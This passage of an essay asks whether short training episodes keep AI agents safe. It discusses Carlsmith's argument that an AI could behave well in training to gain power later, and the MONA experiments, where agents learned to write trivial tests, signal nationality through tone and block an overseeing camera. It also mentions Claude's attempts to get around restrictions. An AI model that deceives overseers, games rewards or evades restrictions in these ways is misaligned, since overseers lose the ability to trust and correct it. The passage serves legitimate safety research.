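A scaffold can take over some of the skills entirely. When Meyerson and colleagues completed a million moves of the Tower of Hanoi, relatively small models that did not reason first were good enough. The software took votes on each move. It also threw away any answer with warning signs such as bad formatting, because a model that gets the format wrong has often made other mistakes. No model in the system had to persist or recover. However, Meyerson and colleagues leave open how software could divide a task into good steps without people's help.

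Many agents can also share a task that is too long for one. Ord compares ten agents that each produce 900,000 tokens of reasoning with one agent that keeps working alone. The ten cannot read all of one another's work without overfilling their contexts, so they have to exchange summaries. But the single agent also has to summarise its work once its context is full. The group may therefore lose little compared with the single agent, and each member has to do only a fraction of the total work. Limiting the length of each agent's training episodes would not directly limit what such a group can do.

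### How cheaply could someone remove the limit?

The answer depends on what the agent lacks. If it can plan but gives up early or doesn't fix its mistakes, a small amount of training on long tasks or a better scaffold might be enough to overcome the weakness. In the experiment with invented recipes, training on 5% of the middle-length examples raised a model's success rate on middle-length tasks from almost zero to more than half. If the agent cannot plan, the weakness is harder to remove, because its trainers would have to teach it to choose and order steps in new situations.

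The strongest models can already write valid plans of several hundred steps for formal puzzles, so a general inability to plan is unlikely to provide protection. Even if an agent could not plan, a person who wanted to misuse it could write the plan once, or have another model write it. An inability to recover from problems is harder to work around, because the agent needs new help whenever something goes wrong.

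Before relying on the limit, a developer would have to try to remove it by giving the agent a memory, a scaffold that restarts failed attempts and a modest number of long examples. If a week of such work made the agent good at long tasks, the limit would offer little protection against anyone else with the same tools. A developer that publishes a model's weights also lets others train it further. When Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max, The Decoder (2026) reported that the company planned to publish the model's weights.

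Developers can also limit an agent while people are using it. *Position* (2025) argues that regulators should base rules for AI agents on the sequences of actions the agents carry out autonomously. A developer could, for example, require a person's approval after every 20 actions. This would restrain an agent whether or not it has the four skills, provided the person can tell where the actions are leading.

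### Do longer episodes change what an AI wants?

An agent might be able to carry out a year-long plan without having any goal that would lead it to make one. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith asks whether longer episodes make an AI more likely to care about what happens after an episode ends. Such a goal could give the AI a reason to behave well in training just so that it can gain power later.

Carlsmith first considers training with month-long episodes. This training can punish an agent for ignoring what its actions cause within the month, but not for ignoring the distant future. It also punishes an agent that gives up reward during the month for something later, though an agent that behaves well in order to get through training avoids this. The basic argument against goals that reach beyond the episode is therefore as strong for five-minute episodes as for year-long ones.

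Even so, Carlsmith thinks that longer episodes raise the risk somewhat. An agent that has practised reasoning about the next month models the future better and is more used to thinking about it, and a long-range goal could build on both. Carlsmith also has a vaguer intuition, which he finds hard to justify, that an agent that cares about a whole year is more likely to end up caring about the indefinite future. An agent that wants only reward within the episode also becomes more dangerous as the episode gets longer, because it has more time to seize control of the reward process and benefit from doing so.

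An AI trained only on short episodes can still learn long-range goals. A company that wants an AI to maximise next year's profit cannot wait a year to score each attempt, but it could reward the AI every day according to whether its work seems likely to raise that profit. If this works, the AI will care about results that come long after its episodes end. The company would also find it harder to tell which long-range goal it had taught, because a judge who predicts the results might miss harm that would be obvious to someone who waited to see them.

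*Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* argues against separating ability from motive, because persistence is already a form of wanting. To reach a difficult target in the real world, an agent must get past obstacles it did not expect and then return to pursuing the same target. If it switched to a different target at each obstacle, it would rarely reach the original one.

The argument is convincing about how an agent behaves during a task. Claude's attempts to get around restrictions, described earlier, look like an agent pursuing a target too persistently. But an agent can pursue one target throughout a month-long project and then stop, so the argument does not show that the agent would want anything afterwards.

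### Shortening the reward instead of the episode

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method that restricts which strategies an agent learns. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The episode can be as long as the developer likes, but the training does not use later results to judge an earlier action. Instead of the full return, it scores an action at step t by

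r(t) + a(t)

where r(t) is the immediate reward and a(t) is an overseer's estimate, made without seeing the results, of how much the action helps with the rest of the task. In the earlier example, a shortcut earned 1 point at once and lost 5 points at step 30. An overseer who foresees the loss gives the shortcut an approval of −5, so its total is −4 and the agent learns to avoid it. If the overseer does not foresee the loss, the agent learns to take the shortcut.

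The purpose is to stop an agent from learning to cheat over several steps in ways that its overseer does not notice. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three settings:

- **Coding:** A Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary RL, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, which its poor programs passed. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but better on hidden ones.
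- **Loans:** The model summarised an application without the applicant's nationality and then decided from the summary. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. With ordinary RL, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone, and described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, nationality had no effect on its decisions.
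- **Boxes:** In a small grid world, the agent should push one box into a hole, and a camera then ends the episode. An agent that optimised over enough steps learned to block the camera with a box and push both boxes in. The MONA agent did not.

The first two settings had only two steps per episode. Short episodes can therefore teach an agent to deceive its overseer, which is a further problem for the first premise of the safety argument.

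MONA does not stop an agent from cheating within a single step. The cheating returned when the loan model's approval came from running a second, frozen model to see what it would decide, because the approval again depended on results. A MONA agent would also struggle to learn a brilliant strategy that its overseer did not understand. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the method for much more capable future systems but advise against using it on today's.

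Good overseers may be hard to build. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) repeated the box experiment and confirmed that the agent cheated in 91.5% of runs with ordinary RL and in none with MONA and a perfect overseer. With the best overseer that learned its judgements from data, the agent still never cheated, but it did the intended task in only 11.9% of runs, compared with 99.9% with the perfect overseer. These were small pilot experiments, so more training might narrow the gap.

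MONA would not keep an AI weak at long tasks, because it aims to let the AI learn long-range plans that an overseer can follow. It also resembles Carlsmith's example of the company that rewards its AI every day for predicted profit, so it could give an AI goals that extend beyond the episode. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model with no incentive to cheat might still cheat for reasons it acquired elsewhere.

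### What developers do now

Leading developers are lengthening their training episodes. *QwenGyre* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that Alibaba uses to train agents on software projects that take hours (reported in October by Daws, 2026, in *Alibaba details QwenGyre to accelerate extreme-horizon agent training*). In one kind of task, the agent reads a written specification and builds a complete software repository. Attempts by a 122-billion-parameter model lasted 1.93 hours on average. The 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen 3.8 made 16 attempts at each task, and for 61% of tasks the longest attempt took at least four hours.

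QwenGyre removes several of the obstacles to long training described earlier. If an attempt runs out of time, an evaluator scores whatever finished work it can test, so the attempt doesn't necessarily score zero. The agent may summarise its history or hand parts of the task to sub-agents, and the training can include the sub-agents' work. The system also moves processors between running attempts and updating the model, so fewer sit idle while the slowest attempts finish. Training the largest model took 75 hours, compared with 135 for a system that permanently assigned each processor to one of those two jobs.

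In those 75 hours, Qwen 3.8 went through 48 training updates, and its score on the repository benchmark rose from 52.5% to 58.5%. With 32 tasks per update, 16 attempts per task and about 700,000 tokens per attempt, the run used about 17 billion tokens. It ran on 192 server nodes, which is expensive for a university but probably not for a company that can build a model of this size. The result does not show what it would cost to teach long tasks from nothing, because Qwen 3.8 was already a capable agent. Wang, Zhou and colleagues also did not train a version on shorter attempts for comparison.

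Models now work alone for much longer than these training attempts. The Decoder's *Alibaba's latest AI model ran autonomously for 35 hours to optimize code* describes how Qwen3.7-Max made 1,158 tool calls while speeding up a program for an unfamiliar chip. Some competing models ended their sessions early. The Decoder also reports that Qwen3.8-Max later spent 16 days building a command-line tool. It turned users' requests into 151 separate issues and worked through about one every two and a half hours, so the run may have depended more on doing many short jobs in a row than on following a 16-day plan. In another run, which had a single aim throughout, the model spent about five days reproducing the main results of a research paper and then improving on its method.

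According to Patel, AI companies are betting that training on millions of tasks with checkable results will teach a general ability to make progress for weeks despite errors and ambiguity. Patel doubts that this ability will carry over to every field. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a software project, but cannot run the same election or court case a thousand times, and the result may take months or years. Simulations can replace some of this practice, but only to the extent that they resemble real events. AI may therefore remain weak at long tasks in such fields for a time, even if no developer chooses to limit it, unless the persistence it learns from software also works there.
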